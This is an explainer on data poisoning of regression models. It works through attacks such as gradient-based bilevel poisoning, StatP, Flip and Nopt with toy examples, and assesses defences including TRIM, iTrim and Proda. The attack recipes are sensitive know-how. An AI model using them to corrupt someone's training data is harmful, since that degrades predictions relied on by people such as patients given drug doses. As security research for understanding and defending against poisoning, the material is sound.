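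Regularisation can reduce the effect of a false point without limiting it. With the ridge penalty used earlier (λ = 1), each unit added to the label of a false point at x = 4 raises the slope by 0.102, which is 18% less than the 0.125 for OLS, but the slope can still be raised without limit. The LASSO has a breakdown point of 1/n, according to *The Influence Function of Penalized Regression Estimators* (2015), and so does LAD with a LASSO penalty. In its proof for a wider family of penalised estimators, *Robust penalized least squares of depth trimmed residuals regression for high-dimensional data* (2023) replaces one data point with a point at input δ and label κδ. The penalty for a slope of κ is fixed, but the loss from missing the point grows with δ, so when δ is large enough, that loss outweighs the penalty.

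A penalty can make an attack more damaging. Ridge shrinks the slope towards zero, which counteracts an attack that steepens the line but strengthens one that flattens it. After adding (4,8), the clean MSE is 0.45 with ridge and 0.75 without. After adding (4,0), it is 0.92 with ridge and still 0.75 without.

### Which models an attacker can reach

An attacker may also want to produce one particular model, such as one that doubles every prediction. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) shows when poisoning can produce a chosen set of coefficients.

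Their condition uses gradients. The gradient of the loss at a given set of coefficients is the direction of change that would raise the loss fastest, and training settles where the average gradient over all the data is zero. A target model is reachable if the poisoned points' gradients can cancel the clean ones there:

g(clean) + α · g(poisoned) = 0

Both terms are averages evaluated at the target, and α is the ratio of poison to clean data. With the squared loss halved to simplify the algebra, the gradient from one point is (predicted − true value) × (1, x).

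Suppose the attacker wants the running example to produce the model y = 2x. This model's prediction is too high by x at each clean point, and the five gradients add up to (10, 30). To cancel them, one false point has to contribute (−10, −30), which is −10 × (1, 3). So its input must be 3, and its label must be 16, which is 10 above the target model's prediction of 6. Adding (3, 16) to the five clean points doubles every prediction exactly.

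With 500 clean points, one false point can still produce the target model, at a poisoning fraction of 0.2%. Its input is again 3, but its label has to be 1,006. An attacker can therefore reach a target model even as the poisoning fraction approaches zero, by making up for fewer points with more extreme values. When Lu and colleagues tested linear regression on a small synthetic dataset, their attack produced the target at every fraction they tried, and the poisoned points lay further from the clean data when there were fewer of them. Adding a penalty on the weights doesn't change this, because it only adds a fixed amount for the false points to cancel. The result also extends to other convex losses that grow without limit, including the LAD and Huber losses, but there the attacker has to use extreme inputs and can't rely on extreme labels.

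Classifiers usually behave differently from regression models. In logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, the loss flattens out towards zero for points that the model classifies correctly with confidence. A false point that the target model misclassifies pushes training away from the target, and one that it classifies correctly with high confidence has almost no effect. The push towards the target is greatest between these extremes. Measured along the direction of the target's weights, it is at most about 0.28 per false point, however extreme the point's features. To reach the target, the attacker must offset the clean data's push away from it, so the ratio of poisoned to clean points must be at least the average push per clean point divided by 0.28. If that average is more than 0.28, the attacker needs more poisoned points than clean ones.

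The threshold protects against only one exact set of coefficients, and an equally harmful set can have a much lower threshold. For a logistic regression model of handwritten digits, Lu and colleagues chose a target that cut accuracy by 70.87 percentage points and had a threshold ratio of 115%. Their attack, Gradient Canceling, could not reach that target with a ratio of 10%, but it still cut accuracy by 63.83 points. Halving the target's weights leaves its classifications unchanged and lowers the threshold to 54%.

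The contrast between regression and classification also depends heavily on letting the attacker choose any values. If the inputs and labels in the running example must stay between 0 and 4, regression has a threshold too. At the target y = 2x, the five clean points contribute 30 to the slope part of the gradient, and a false point can contribute at best −2, at (1,4). The attacker would therefore need at least 15 false points, a poisoning fraction of 75%. Bounds also have a large effect on classifiers. When Lu and colleagues clipped their poisoned digits to the range of the clean data, the damage at a ratio of 10% fell from 63.83 points to 26.77. Their attack is also white-box, which they acknowledge may not always be realistic.

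Later work has mostly continued to study classifiers and neural networks. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) applied gradient cancelling to the features that a pre-trained network computes, so the attacker must still find real inputs that produce those features. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used the threshold to predict which individual images would be hard to attack. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) compared poisoning with attacks that submit false gradients directly, and found that poisoning could mimic them but succeeded less often.

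*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) gives a short proof that a single false point can make least-squares linear regression return any parameters an attacker chooses, and notes that bounding the features prevents this. The proof assumes that the attacker controls every feature, so it doesn't apply to models with a constant term, which the attacker can't change. In the running example, for instance, no single added point can change the fitted line to y = 2, but adding both (0, 4.5) and (4, −0.5) can.

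Hoang then considers one more robust training method, which replaces the average gradient with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the individual gradients, so that no single false point can dominate. He proves that with H honest points, P poisoned points and at least 169H²/P² parameters, attackers can almost always make any target a point where training stops. This is because in high dimensions honest gradients point in nearly unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while the attacker can point all of theirs the same way. With one poisoned point per hundred honest ones, the result applies to models with about 1.7 million parameters or more. The theorem as stated also requires roughly 150 billion honest points for a model of that size, although Hoang outlines a version for smaller datasets.

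## Choosing poisoned points by optimisation

With one feature and five clean points, a formula is enough to find the most damaging false point. The house dataset that Jagielski and colleagues attacked has 275 features, and an attacker might add dozens of records whose effects depend on each other, so no simple formula works. Attackers instead start with rough false points and improve them in small steps, calculating how each change would affect the retrained model.

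### Training inside the attacker's problem

Because a poisoner controls the model only through its training data, the attack is a bilevel problem:

maximise over P: MSE(V, θ*)

subject to: θ* minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

Here P is the set of poisoned points, D is the clean training data, V is a clean validation set, and θ contains the coefficients, w and b. L is the training loss, which is the MSE plus any penalty on the weights. The inner level is ordinary training on D and P together. At the outer level, the attacker searches for the P that maximises the trained model's error on V.

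The validation set must not contain poisoned points. If it did, the attacker could get a high score by submitting points that no line fits, without doing much harm to predictions on real data.

In the running example, with V as the five clean points and all values limited to between 0 and 4, the outer level has two solutions for a single false point. One is the familiar (4,0), and the other is (0,4), which gives the line 1.5 + 0.5x. Both raise the MSE to 0.75.

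Replacing V with a few chosen inputs makes the attack targeted and leaves the inner level unchanged. An attacker who only wants to spoil the prediction at x = 3 would maximise (3 − f(3))². The two corners are no longer equally effective, because (4,0) produces a squared error of 1 at x = 3, the most one point can cause, while (0,4) leaves the prediction correct. Jagielski and colleagues note that their derivation also covers targeted attacks, but they tested only indiscriminate ones.

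### Differentiating the training optimum

To improve a poisoned point, the attacker uses the gradient of the outer objective, which gives the direction in which changing the point's features and label raises the validation MSE fastest. They take a small step in that direction, move the point back inside the allowed range if it has left, and repeat.

Write z for the false point's features and label, and W for the validation MSE. Since z affects W only through the trained coefficients, the chain rule gives

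dW/dz = (dθ*/dz)ᵀ · ∂W/∂θ

The factor ∂W/∂θ is easy to compute, because it only measures how the validation error changes with the coefficients. The factor dθ*/dz is harder, because it measures how the trained coefficients change when one training point changes. The attacker could estimate it by changing each of the point's values slightly and retraining, but on the house data this would take 276 retrainings per false point per step.

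Implicit differentiation avoids the retraining. At the training optimum, the gradient of the training loss is zero:

∇L(θ*, z) = 0

If z changes a little, θ* has to change by just enough to keep the gradient at zero. Differentiating the equation with respect to z and rearranging gives

dθ*/dz = −H⁻¹ · ∂(∇L)/∂z

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the coefficients. It describes how sharply the loss curves around the optimum. Where the loss is nearly flat, a small change in the data can move the coefficients a long way.

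Suppose the false point starts at (3,1). The trained line is then about 0.846x, and W is 0.142. Using half the sum of squared residuals as the training loss, H for the six points is

| | b | w |
|---|---|---|
| **b** | 6 | 13 |
| **w** | 13 | 39 |

The entries of H are the number of points, the sum of their inputs and the sum of their squared inputs. Multiplying the inverse of H by (1, 3) shows that raising the false label by one unit would leave b unchanged and raise the slope by 1/13. The slope is already too low, so raising it reduces W, at a rate of 1.85 per unit of slope. So dW/dy = −1.85/13 = −0.142, and the attacker should lower the label. The same calculation for the input gives dW/dx = 0.193, so the attacker should also move the point right. Repeating these steps takes the point to the corner (4,0).

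Jagielski and colleagues found that this pattern holds more generally. For least squares, each optimisation step moves the false label further from the clean line on the same side, so optimised points tend to end up at the edges of the allowed range.

The derivative is exact for OLS and ridge regression because their training loss is convex. When the loss has a single minimum, its gradient is zero only there, so the formula describes the model that the victim will train. LASSO is also convex, but its penalty has a kink at zero, so a weight that LASSO has set to exactly zero usually stays there when the data change slightly. Jagielski and colleagues' formula leaves out this effect, which makes it an approximation for LASSO.

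An exact gradient still doesn't guarantee the best attack. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that the outer problem is generally not convex even when the inner one is, and that finding its global maximum is computationally intractable in general. Gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum, so the damage from a published attack is a lower bound on the damage a perfect attacker could do.

### Approximations for neural networks

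Neural networks cause two problems for this method. First, the time needed to solve the linear system grows with the cube of the number of parameters, and Müller and colleagues note that even small pre-trained networks have a few million. For a network with one million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries. Second, the formula assumes training has reached an exact optimum, which neural network training generally doesn't.

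The conjugate gradient method makes a large Hessian manageable. The attacker needs only the product of the inverse Hessian and one vector, which the method finds without building the Hessian. However, the model must still finish training first.

Reverse-mode differentiation removes that requirement by treating training as a list of steps. Each step of gradient descent is

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η∇L(θₜ₋₁, z)

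where η is the step size. The attacker runs T steps, then works backwards from the last to the first, adding up how z influenced each one. This gives the derivative of what training actually did, not of an optimum that it may never reach. T can also be much smaller than in full training, in which case the result is a truncated approximation. Muñoz-González and colleagues brought the technique to poisoning in 2017.

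We can see the effect of truncation by fixing b at 0 in the running example and training only the slope, with η = 0.1 and half the MSE as the loss. The exact derivative of the slope with respect to the false label is 1/13. After T steps, the truncated derivative is (1 − 0.35ᵀ)/13, which is 65% of the exact value after one step and 96% after three. A network has no such simple formula, and using too few steps can give a poor gradient.

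The computational requirements below come from *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023). d is the number of parameters, T the number of truncated steps, F the number of steps in full training, and κ a measure of how uneven the loss's curvature is. The memory column excludes the space needed to store the poisoned points.

| Method | Time grows with | Memory grows with | Needs finished training |
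|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | d³ | d² | Yes |
| Conjugate gradient | (F + √κ) × d | d | Yes |
| Reverse mode | T × d | T × d | No |
| Forward mode | T × d × number of values to optimise | d × number of values to optimise | No |

Forward mode calculates the same derivatives as reverse mode, but during training instead of afterwards. The computation it needs grows with the number of values the attacker is adjusting, which rules it out for most poisoning. In one of the 2023 experiments, the attacker optimised 350 images of 784 pixels at once, or 274,400 values.

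### The 2018 experiments

Jagielski and colleagues describe their work as the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression. Mei and Zhu had already poisoned linear regression, among other models, in 2015, according to Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' 2026 survey of earlier work, but later papers on regression use the study by Jagielski and colleagues as their point of comparison.

It used three datasets: warfarin doses for 5,700 patients, interest rates on loans from the Lending Club website, and the house prices. The researchers took 1,400 records from each, scaled every feature and label to the range 0 to 1, and split the records equally between training, validation and testing. They then poisoned the training set at fractions from 4% to 20% and averaged the results over five runs.

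The baseline for Jagielski and colleagues was an attack that Xiao and colleagues had designed for classifiers in 2015. It copies random training points, inverts their labels from y to 1 − y, and then optimises only the features. Its outer objective is the loss on the clean training data, so the attacker does not need to collect a validation set. Jagielski and colleagues tried three changes. They started each label at 0 or 1, whichever was farther from its original value, optimised the label together with the features, and used the MSE on separate validation data as the outer objective.

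The running example shows why labels matter. If the false point starts at (3,1) and its label can't change, the attacker does best by moving it to (4,1), which gives an MSE of 0.42. Optimising the label as well raises the MSE to 0.75. The attacker can also reach 0.75 by moving only the input if the label starts at 0.

The results for LASSO on the house data are less tidy:

| Starting label | Values optimised | Outer objective | MSE at 12% poison | MSE at 20% poison |
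|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted (baseline) | Features | Training loss | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| Far end | Features | Training loss | 0.080 | 0.172 |
| Inverted | Features and label | Training loss | 0.040 | 0.052 |
| Far end | Features and label | Training loss | 0.080 | 0.172 |
| Inverted | Features and label | Validation MSE | 0.369 | 0.369 |

The study's headline result is an MSE 6.83 times the baseline's (0.369 against 0.054). Jagielski and colleagues present this as evidence for optimising labels and features together, but the outer objective seems to matter far more here. With the training loss as the objective, also optimising the label changed the MSE from 0.054 to 0.052. Switching the objective to the validation MSE then raised the attack's MSE about sevenfold, to 0.369. The table has no row that combines the validation objective with fixed labels, so we can't tell how much optimising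 the label contributed to the final figure.

The study's results as a whole are better evidence for label optimisation. Jagielski and colleagues list the best attack for each of six combinations of model and dataset, and five of these attacks optimise the label. The exception is the attack on ridge regression with the loan data.

The validation objective probably helped so much partly because the house data have 275 features but only about 467 training records. A model can fit those records well and still predict new prices badly, so training error is a poor measure of the damage from poisoning. On the loan data, which have 89 features, switching to the validation objective raised the MSE for LASSO by only 17.5%.

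At 12% poison, the best attack did almost 11 times as much damage as the baseline, a larger ratio than the 6.83 figure. The MSE under that attack stayed at 0.369 as the poisoned fraction rose to 20%, so the extra poison did no further damage.

An MSE of 0.369 is very high for labels between 0 and 1. The poisoned model did worse than always predicting 0.5, which would give an MSE of at most 0.25.

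The study also reports that poisoning raised the MSE to as much as 155.7 times that of the clean model. This ratio depends heavily on how accurate the clean model was. The loan data don't fit a straight line well, so the clean error was already high, and Jagielski and colleagues found that all their attacks were less effective there. For LASSO at 20% poison, the best attack on the loan data reached an MSE of 0.0376, compared with 0.027 for the baseline. The ratio of 155.7 is a best case for the attacker, and nothing close to it should be expected on an arbitrary dataset.

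### A fast attack from summary statistics

Since optimised points usually end up near the corners of the allowed range, an attacker could place them there to begin with. Jagielski and colleagues' statistical attack, StatP, does this in three steps:

1. Draw random points from a normal distribution with the same averages and covariances as the training features.
2. Round each feature to the nearest end of its range.
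3. Ask the victim's model for a prediction at each point, and set the label to the opposite end of the range.

In the five-point example, every StatP point would be (4,0) or (0,4), the same corners that gradient ascent finds. With 275 features there are 2²⁷⁵ corners, and a random one is unlikely to be the best, so optimisation may find a better one.

The optimised attacks generally did more damage than StatP, but not always by much. For ridge regression on the warfarin and loan data, the two did similar damage. For LASSO on the loan data, StatP beat the best optimised attack by 11%, which shows that gradient ascent had not reached the true maximum.

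StatP is much faster than the optimised attack. On the house data, the optimised attack took about 337 seconds for ridge and 408 for LASSO, while StatP produced the same number of points in around a tenth of a second. But seven minutes is hardly an obstacle for an attack that someone runs once, before the victim trains a model. It seems more important that StatP needs less information. It requires the averages and covariances of the features and the ability to query the model, but not the training data or the learning algorithm.

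StatP also transfers more reliably to other training sets. In the substitute-data test described earlier, all three exceptions were optimised attacks, while StatP's MSE stayed within 11.4% of the original. This makes sense because averages and covariances differ little between random samples of the same population, while an optimised point can be fitted to the quirks of one sample.

Müller and colleagues object that an attacker may not be able to query the trained model. They also found that StatP barely works on nonlinear models. With 10% poison, a neural network's MSE rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. Their explanation is that real records rarely have all their features at the extremes, so a flexible model can learn the false labels in those empty corners and still fit the real data. A linear model can only fit the false labels by tilting as a whole, which changes its predictions on the real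 data too.

### Changing only the labels

That explanation suggests putting false labels where the real data are, as Müller and colleagues' attack, Flip, does. The attacker takes real records from a substitute dataset, picks those whose labels are closest to either end of the allowed range, and moves each label to the opposite end without changing the features. Flip needs no gradients, no queries and no knowledge of the model.

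If the attacker's substitute data were the five points of the running example, two Flip points would again be (0,4) and (4,0), and adding both would raise the MSE to 1.58. The three attacks give the same result here only because the largest inputs have the largest labels. In a dataset with many features, a record with an extreme label can have ordinary features, so Flip generally produces points with less leverage than StatP does.

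Müller and colleagues tested Flip on 26 datasets, including the three from 2018, with up to 10% poison. They trained seven kinds of model: ridge, LASSO, elastic net (which combines the ridge and LASSO penalties), Huber regression, a neural network, and two kernel methods, which fit curves by comparing inputs with the training points. Adding 4% poison doubled the MSE of most models, and the damage grew roughly in proportion to the amount of poison.

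Two models, Huber regression and support vector regression (one of the kernel methods), held up much better. Both limit the influence of large residuals. Huber regression is vulnerable to false points with extreme inputs, but Flip only uses inputs from real records.

Most of the clean models had an average MSE of around 0.003 on labels scaled from 0 to 1, so doubling it raises the typical error only from about 5% of the range to about 8%. Whether that matters depends on how much error is tolerable. The result is still worrying because the attack is simple and worked on most models without any tailoring.

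### An objective that counts the poison

In *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, Wen and colleagues kept the 2018 method but changed its outer objective. Their attack, Nopt, maximises

E = | L(D ∪ P) / L(D) − N/n |

where N is the total number of points and n is the number of clean ones. If the added points resembled the clean data, the loss would grow in proportion to the number of points, and E would be zero. Since L(D), N and n are fixed, raising E in practice means raising the total squared error on the clean and poisoned points together.

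At a 20% poisoning rate, Nopt produced a higher MSE than the 2018 attack, as run by Wen and colleagues, in all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets. They reported gains of 1.2 times on the warfarin data, 1.3 on houses, 1.5 on loans and 4.0 on bicycle rentals.

It isn't clear that this means more harm to users. Wen and colleagues explain the result as an effect on the model's MSE "on the training data set", to which Nopt adds points chosen to fit badly. After adding (4,0) to the running example, the squared errors on the six points total 10, of which 6.25 comes from the false point. The MSE over all six points is 1.67, more than twice the 0.75 that users with clean inputs would experience.

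The two objectives can also rank poisoned points differently. The points (2,0) and (4,2) both lie 2 below the clean line, but (2,0) is the stronger attack by total squared error (3.33 against 2.5), while (4,2) is stronger by clean MSE (0.19 against 0.11). A central point moves the line less, so its own residual stays larger, and that residual counts towards the total squared error.

The original results also cast doubt on Nopt's advantage over the 2018 attack. For LASSO on the house data at 20% poison, Wen and colleagues report an MSE of 0.085 for the 2018 attack and 0.10 for Nopt, but Jagielski and colleagues' own best figure for the same model, dataset and fraction was 0.369. The two studies may have measured different things or set up the attack differently. Either way, these figures don't establish that Nopt beats the 2018 attack at its best. A fair test would run both attacks with the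 validation objective and score them on clean test data.

### Poisoning the choice of regularisation

So far the penalty strength λ has been fixed. In practice, practitioners choose it, usually by trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-back data. Poisoned data can change that choice. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues (2023) argue that attacks that ignore this effect give a misleading picture of a model's robustness.

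Their version adds the defender's choice of λ to the outer level:

minimise over λ, maximise over P: loss on V

subject to: θ* minimises L(D ∪ P, θ, λ)

The defender tunes λ to minimise the loss on a small trusted dataset V, while the attacker, who also knows V, tries to maximise it. Both use reverse-mode gradients, the attacker for gradient ascent and the defender for gradient descent.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested this on logistic regression and small neural networks that sorted images into two classes, such as the handwritten digits 0 and 8. They used three image datasets with 5,000 training images each and replaced up to 35% of the images with poisoned ones. The attacks on logistic regression were very effective when there was no penalty, or when λ was chosen on clean data and then held fixed. A large fixed λ limited the damage but made the model less accurate when there was no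 attack. Choosing λ again on the trusted data gave good accuracy without poison and only a moderate rise in error with poison. The chosen λ rose as the amount of poison increased, then levelled off.

The protection depends on the trusted set. Ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly splits one dataset into training and validation parts, would leave poison in both. A bigger trusted set didn't always help, because the attacker could use it to design points that worked better on new data.

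These experiments covered only classifiers, and the benefit may not carry over to regression. Shrinking a linear classifier's weights and constant by the same factor leaves its decisions unchanged. In regression, as the earlier ridge examples showed, shrinking the slope helps against an attack that steepens the line but not against one that flattens it.

Tuning λ doesn't remove this asymmetry. In the running example, a defender who tunes ridge regression on the five clean points will choose λ ≈ 1.6 against (4,8), which reduces the MSE from 0.75 to 0.42. Against (4,0), the best choice is λ = 0, and the MSE stays at 0.75. An attacker who knows that the defender will tune λ can therefore choose the flattening attack. With many features, regularisation also stops a model from fitting individual false points too closely, so it could still help on real data.

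The existing regression results offer only indirect evidence. Müller and colleagues chose each model's settings again by cross-validation on the poisoned data, and Flip still doubled most models' errors. This supports the warning about cross-validation, but they didn't test a trusted set. Carnerero Cano (2024), in *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning*, also applied the attack on λ to classifiers and treated regression separately.

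### A newer test of the bilevel attack

In a 2026 study, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues again ran a bilevel attack on regression, using reverse-mode gradients instead of the exact formula. Their attacker could also try to avoid detection, but setting the stealth weight to 1 turns this off, so the attack only maximises damage. They tested the attack on four datasets (loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and household energy use), averaged the results over ten random splits, and used poisoning fractions up to 45%.

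The basic finding of the 2018 study held up in this newer test. The attack again increased the test error of undefended linear regression, including on the loan data, the only dataset the two studies share. The researchers also extended the method beyond linear models by attacking neural networks with two hidden layers, and believe they were the first to analyse optimal indiscriminate poisoning of such networks in regression. When a high fraction of the points is poisoned, though, some of the damage may come from lost data, because the false points replaced clean ones instead of adding to them.

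The 2026 experiments don't settle the more specific claims. They evaluate only the researchers' own attack, so they don't show how StatP, Flip or Nopt would compare with it, and they don't repeat the 2018 comparison that produced the 6.83 figure. They also don't test whether tuning λ on trusted data would protect a regression model. Cross-validation on clean data gave such a low λ that the researchers set it to zero for the main experiments.

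## Filtering poisoned points out of the training data

Deleting the worst-fitting points only once is an unreliable defence because the poisoned points have already pulled the model towards themselves. In the earlier example, after (12, 0) was added to the five clean points, the clean point at x = 4 had the largest residual. Filtering defences therefore usually alternate between fitting and deleting, so that each deletion can improve the next fit.

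### How TRIM works

Jagielski and colleagues published a filter called TRIM alongside their 2018 attacks. The defender tells TRIM how many of the points are clean, n, and it then does the following:

1. Fit the model to a starting subset of n points.
2. Compute the residual of every point in the dataset, including those outside the subset.
3. Keep the n points with the smallest residuals.
4. Refit the model to those points, and repeat from step 2 until the loss stops falling.

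A discarded point can come back in a later round if the new line passes close to it. In effect, TRIM searches for a least trimmed squares fit, except that it keeps n points instead of just over half and can include a ridge or LASSO penalty.

Jagielski and colleagues start from a random subset. The examples below start from the fit to all the points, so that the results don't depend on chance.

Suppose an attacker adds a false point at (4,0) to the five clean ones. The fit to all six is 0.5 + 0.5x. The false point has an absolute residual of 2.5, and no clean point's exceeds 1.5. TRIM keeps the five points with the smallest residuals, so it drops the false one, and the next fit is y = x.

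With three copies of (4,0), TRIM goes wrong:

| Points in the fit | Fitted line | Size of error at (4,0) | Size of error at (4,4) | MSE on the clean points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.857 + 0.143x | 1.43 | 2.57 | 2.20 |
| (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) and two copies of (4,0) | 0.875 − 0.125x | 0.38 | 3.63 | 4.42 |
| (0,0), (1,1) and all three copies of (4,0) | 0.474 − 0.105x | 0.05 | 3.95 | 5.46 |

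The first fitted line passes closer to the false points than to (4,4), so TRIM discards (4,4) and (3,3) and keeps two of the false points. That pulls the line down further, and in the next round the third false point replaces (2,2). The selection then stops changing, with all three false points kept and three of the five clean points discarded. The MSE is 5.46, compared with 2.20 with no defence.

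Nothing in TRIM's own output would reveal this. On the five points it kept, the MSE is only 0.13.

TRIM would have succeeded with a better starting subset. If it had started with (0,0), (2,2), (3,3), (4,4) and one false point, it would first have fitted the line y = 0.5 + 0.5x. All three false points would then have had residuals of 2.5, and TRIM would have dropped them. A defender could run TRIM from many random subsets and keep the result with the lowest loss. In this example, a correct run has a loss of zero.

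A single false point can defeat TRIM if its leverage is high enough. With (12,0) added to the clean data, TRIM can start from six different subsets of five points, and only the one without the false point leads to y = x. From any of the others, TRIM keeps (12,0) and discards a clean point from one end of the line. Limits on the inputs therefore matter for TRIM, as they did for Huber regression.

### What TRIM's theorem guarantees

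Jagielski and colleagues prove that TRIM always stops. Neither step of a round can raise the loss, and there are only finitely many subsets to visit. They also prove a bound on the error in a few lines.

Let α be the poison-to-clean ratio, and let L* be the training loss of the model fitted to the clean data alone. Among all possible subsets of n points, consider the one with the lowest training loss, and call its model θ̂. The clean dataset is itself a subset of n points, so the loss of θ̂ on its own subset is at most L*. That subset can contain at most αn false points, which leaves at least (1 − α)n clean ones. Their squared errors add up to no more than the total for the whole subset, but the average is over fewer points, so

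MSE(D′, θ̂) ≤ L* / (1 − α)

where D′ is a set of (1 − α)n clean points. The proof needs α to be below 1 but assumes nothing about how the attacker chose the false points or how the clean data are distributed.

The bound applies to the best subset, which TRIM may not find. In the example with three false points, α is 0.6 and L* is zero, so by the theorem θ̂ has no error on at least two clean points. Any line through two of the clean points is y = x, so the best subset gives the right answer. TRIM instead stopped at a local minimum and missed all five clean points by at least 0.47. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find the global minimum.

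The bound also leaves out αn of the clean points, and the error on those can be large. Suppose the clean data are four copies of (0,0) and one point at (4,4), and the attacker adds (4,0). The lines y = x and y = 0 each fit five of the six points perfectly, so both are global optima. If the defender gets y = 0, the theorem holds because four clean points have no error, but the prediction for the clean point at (4,4) is wrong by 4.

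Jagielski and colleagues argue that when α is small, the error on the covered points should be close to the error on all the clean data. That would be reasonable if the uncovered points were a random sample, but the attacker influences which points are left uncovered. In a medical dataset, these could be a small group of unusual patients whose records the attacker has imitated with false doses.

The paper summarizes the theorem as saying that the error rises by a factor of at most 1.25 when α is at most 20%. Because α is the ratio of poisoned to clean points, an α of 20% corresponds to a poisoning fraction of 16.7%. At a fraction of 20%, the highest in the paper's experiments, α is 0.25, the factor is 1.33, and the bound covers only 75% of the clean points. For ridge and LASSO, L* also includes the penalty, so the bound on the MSE is even looser.

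### TRIM against older defences

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM against their best optimised attacks on ridge regression and LASSO, using the warfarin, loan and house data. In every case, the MSE was at most 1% higher than the clean model's. For LASSO on the house data it was 6.42% lower, probably because TRIM also discarded some genuine records that fitted badly.

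They compared it with three older methods: Huber regression, RANSAC and RONI. RANSAC fits a model to a random sample of the data, counts how many other points lie far from the model, and tries again if there are too many. RONI (Reject On Negative Impact) comes from research on spam filters. It trains the model with and without each point and rejects points that make predictions on a validation sample much worse.

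| Defence | Reported result for ridge regression | Average running time on the house data |
|---|---|---|
| TRIM | Within 1% of the clean model's MSE | 0.02 seconds |
| RANSAC | 4.66 times the clean model's MSE | 0.33 seconds |
| RONI | 18% higher MSE than with no defence | 15.69 seconds |
| Huber regression | 3.28 times the MSE with no defence | 7.86 seconds |

The last two rows use a harsher baseline than the others. The attack raised the MSE of undefended ridge regression to as much as 60 times the clean value, and Huber regression and RONI could increase it further. The researchers gave Huber regression and RANSAC the best of five settings each, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain their results.

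RONI fails because, when an attacker spreads the damage over dozens of false house sales, removing any one of them changes little. In spam filtering, by contrast, a single email containing every word in the dictionary can visibly damage the filter. RONI's validation sample can also contain poisoned points.

Jagielski and colleagues say the other methods failed because they look for outliers, whereas the poisoned points resemble clean data. This can only be part of the reason, because points that resembled clean data in every respect would have small residuals, and TRIM would keep them. The poisoned points in these experiments must still have fitted badly enough for TRIM to find them.

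Huber regression did far better against Flip, a label-changing attack by Müller and colleagues. When they used Flip to add 2% poison to the warfarin data, the median across seven models of the average absolute error in dose rose from 8.49 to 11.07. Huber regression's error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46, probably because Flip doesn't create the extreme inputs that defeat it. Huber regression could be a good choice for a defender who can verify the features of each record but not the labels.

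### Guessing the amount of poison

TRIM takes the number of points to keep as an input, and in the 2018 experiments Jagielski and colleagues set it to the true number of unpoisoned points. A real defender doesn't know this number, and may not even know whether an attack has happened.

Müller and colleagues tested how much TRIM depends on a correct guess of the poisoning rate. They poisoned the three 2018 datasets at 4% and ran TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%. Test error was lowest when the guess was right. Guessing too low left poisoned points in the training set, while guessing too high removed genuine records containing information the model needed. A cautious defender who always assumes heavy poisoning therefore loses accuracy, even when nobody has attacked.

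Cross-validation on the poisoned data can't find the right guess for how much of the data is poisoned, so iTrim, Müller and colleagues' improved version of TRIM, uses the training loss instead. It runs TRIM with a series of increasing guesses. The loss falls steeply while each increase removes some very badly fitting poisoned points, then levels off once only ordinary records are left to remove. iTrim stops at the first guess where the loss differs from the previous one by less than a small threshold, 0.001 in their experiments.

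With one false point at (4,0) in the running example, the training MSE is 1.67 if TRIM removes nothing and 0 if it removes one or two points. The error levels off after one removal, but the rule as written picks two because it stops only after a flat step. iTrim therefore tends to remove slightly too many points.

On 26 datasets poisoned with Flip, iTrim consistently beat a version of TRIM that assumed 14% poison. The gap was widest when the actual poisoning rate was much lower than 14%. On the warfarin data with 2% poison, iTrim reduced the median error from 11.07 to 8.51, close to the 8.49 on clean data. Flip had cut the number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose (within 20% of the correct one) by about 21%, and iTrim reversed nearly all of that loss. Each run took 1.6 minutes on average.

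These results depend on poison that fits very badly, as Flip's does. Poison closer to the clean data would make the levelling-off harder to see. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' 2026 attack produces such poison, and they tested it against several filters, including the newer BayesClean.

### Proda, and the price of trying many starts

TRIM's failure with three false points came from a bad start. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* describes a defence called Proda that makes a very large number of small starts instead:

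1. Draw many random groups of γ points each, and fit a model to each group.
2. For each model, take the n points closest to it and refit the model to them.
3. Keep the refitted model with the lowest MSE on its own n points.

If a fraction φ of the data is poisoned, a group of γ points is entirely clean with probability of about (1 − φ)^γ. To make the chance of drawing no clean group at all as small as ε, the defender needs

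β = log ε / log(1 − (1 − φ)^γ)

groups. Wen and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁵.

In the example with three copies of (4,0), φ is 0.375. A line needs two points, so γ can be 2, and the formula gives 24 pairs. Fitting a line to any two clean points gives y = x. The five points closest to that line are the clean ones, and their MSE is zero, so Proda returns the right answer where TRIM did not.

The group size γ must be at least the number of features plus one, and the number of groups Proda needs grows exponentially with γ. When 20% of the points are poisoned, it needs about 37 groups of 6 points, but more than 800,000 groups of 50. Wen and colleagues put the running time at 0.037 seconds for groups of 6 and 807 seconds for groups of 50. Because of computational limits, they tested defences using only three to eight features from each dataset. On the house data with all 275 features, Proda would need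 about 6 × 10²⁷ groups.

Wen and colleagues present Proda as the faster method because TRIM's running time could be exponential in the worst case. TRIM could visit every subset of n points before it stops, which they estimate would take more than 5⁸⁰ seconds for 300 clean points and 20% poison. This estimate assumes the maximum number of rounds, an upper limit that Jagielski and colleagues had already given, and neither study describes a dataset on which TRIM comes close to it. In practice TRIM stopped within a few dozen rounds, and Wen and colleagues estimate that it took 0.021 seconds on average. Proda's running time is predictable but too long for most real datasets.

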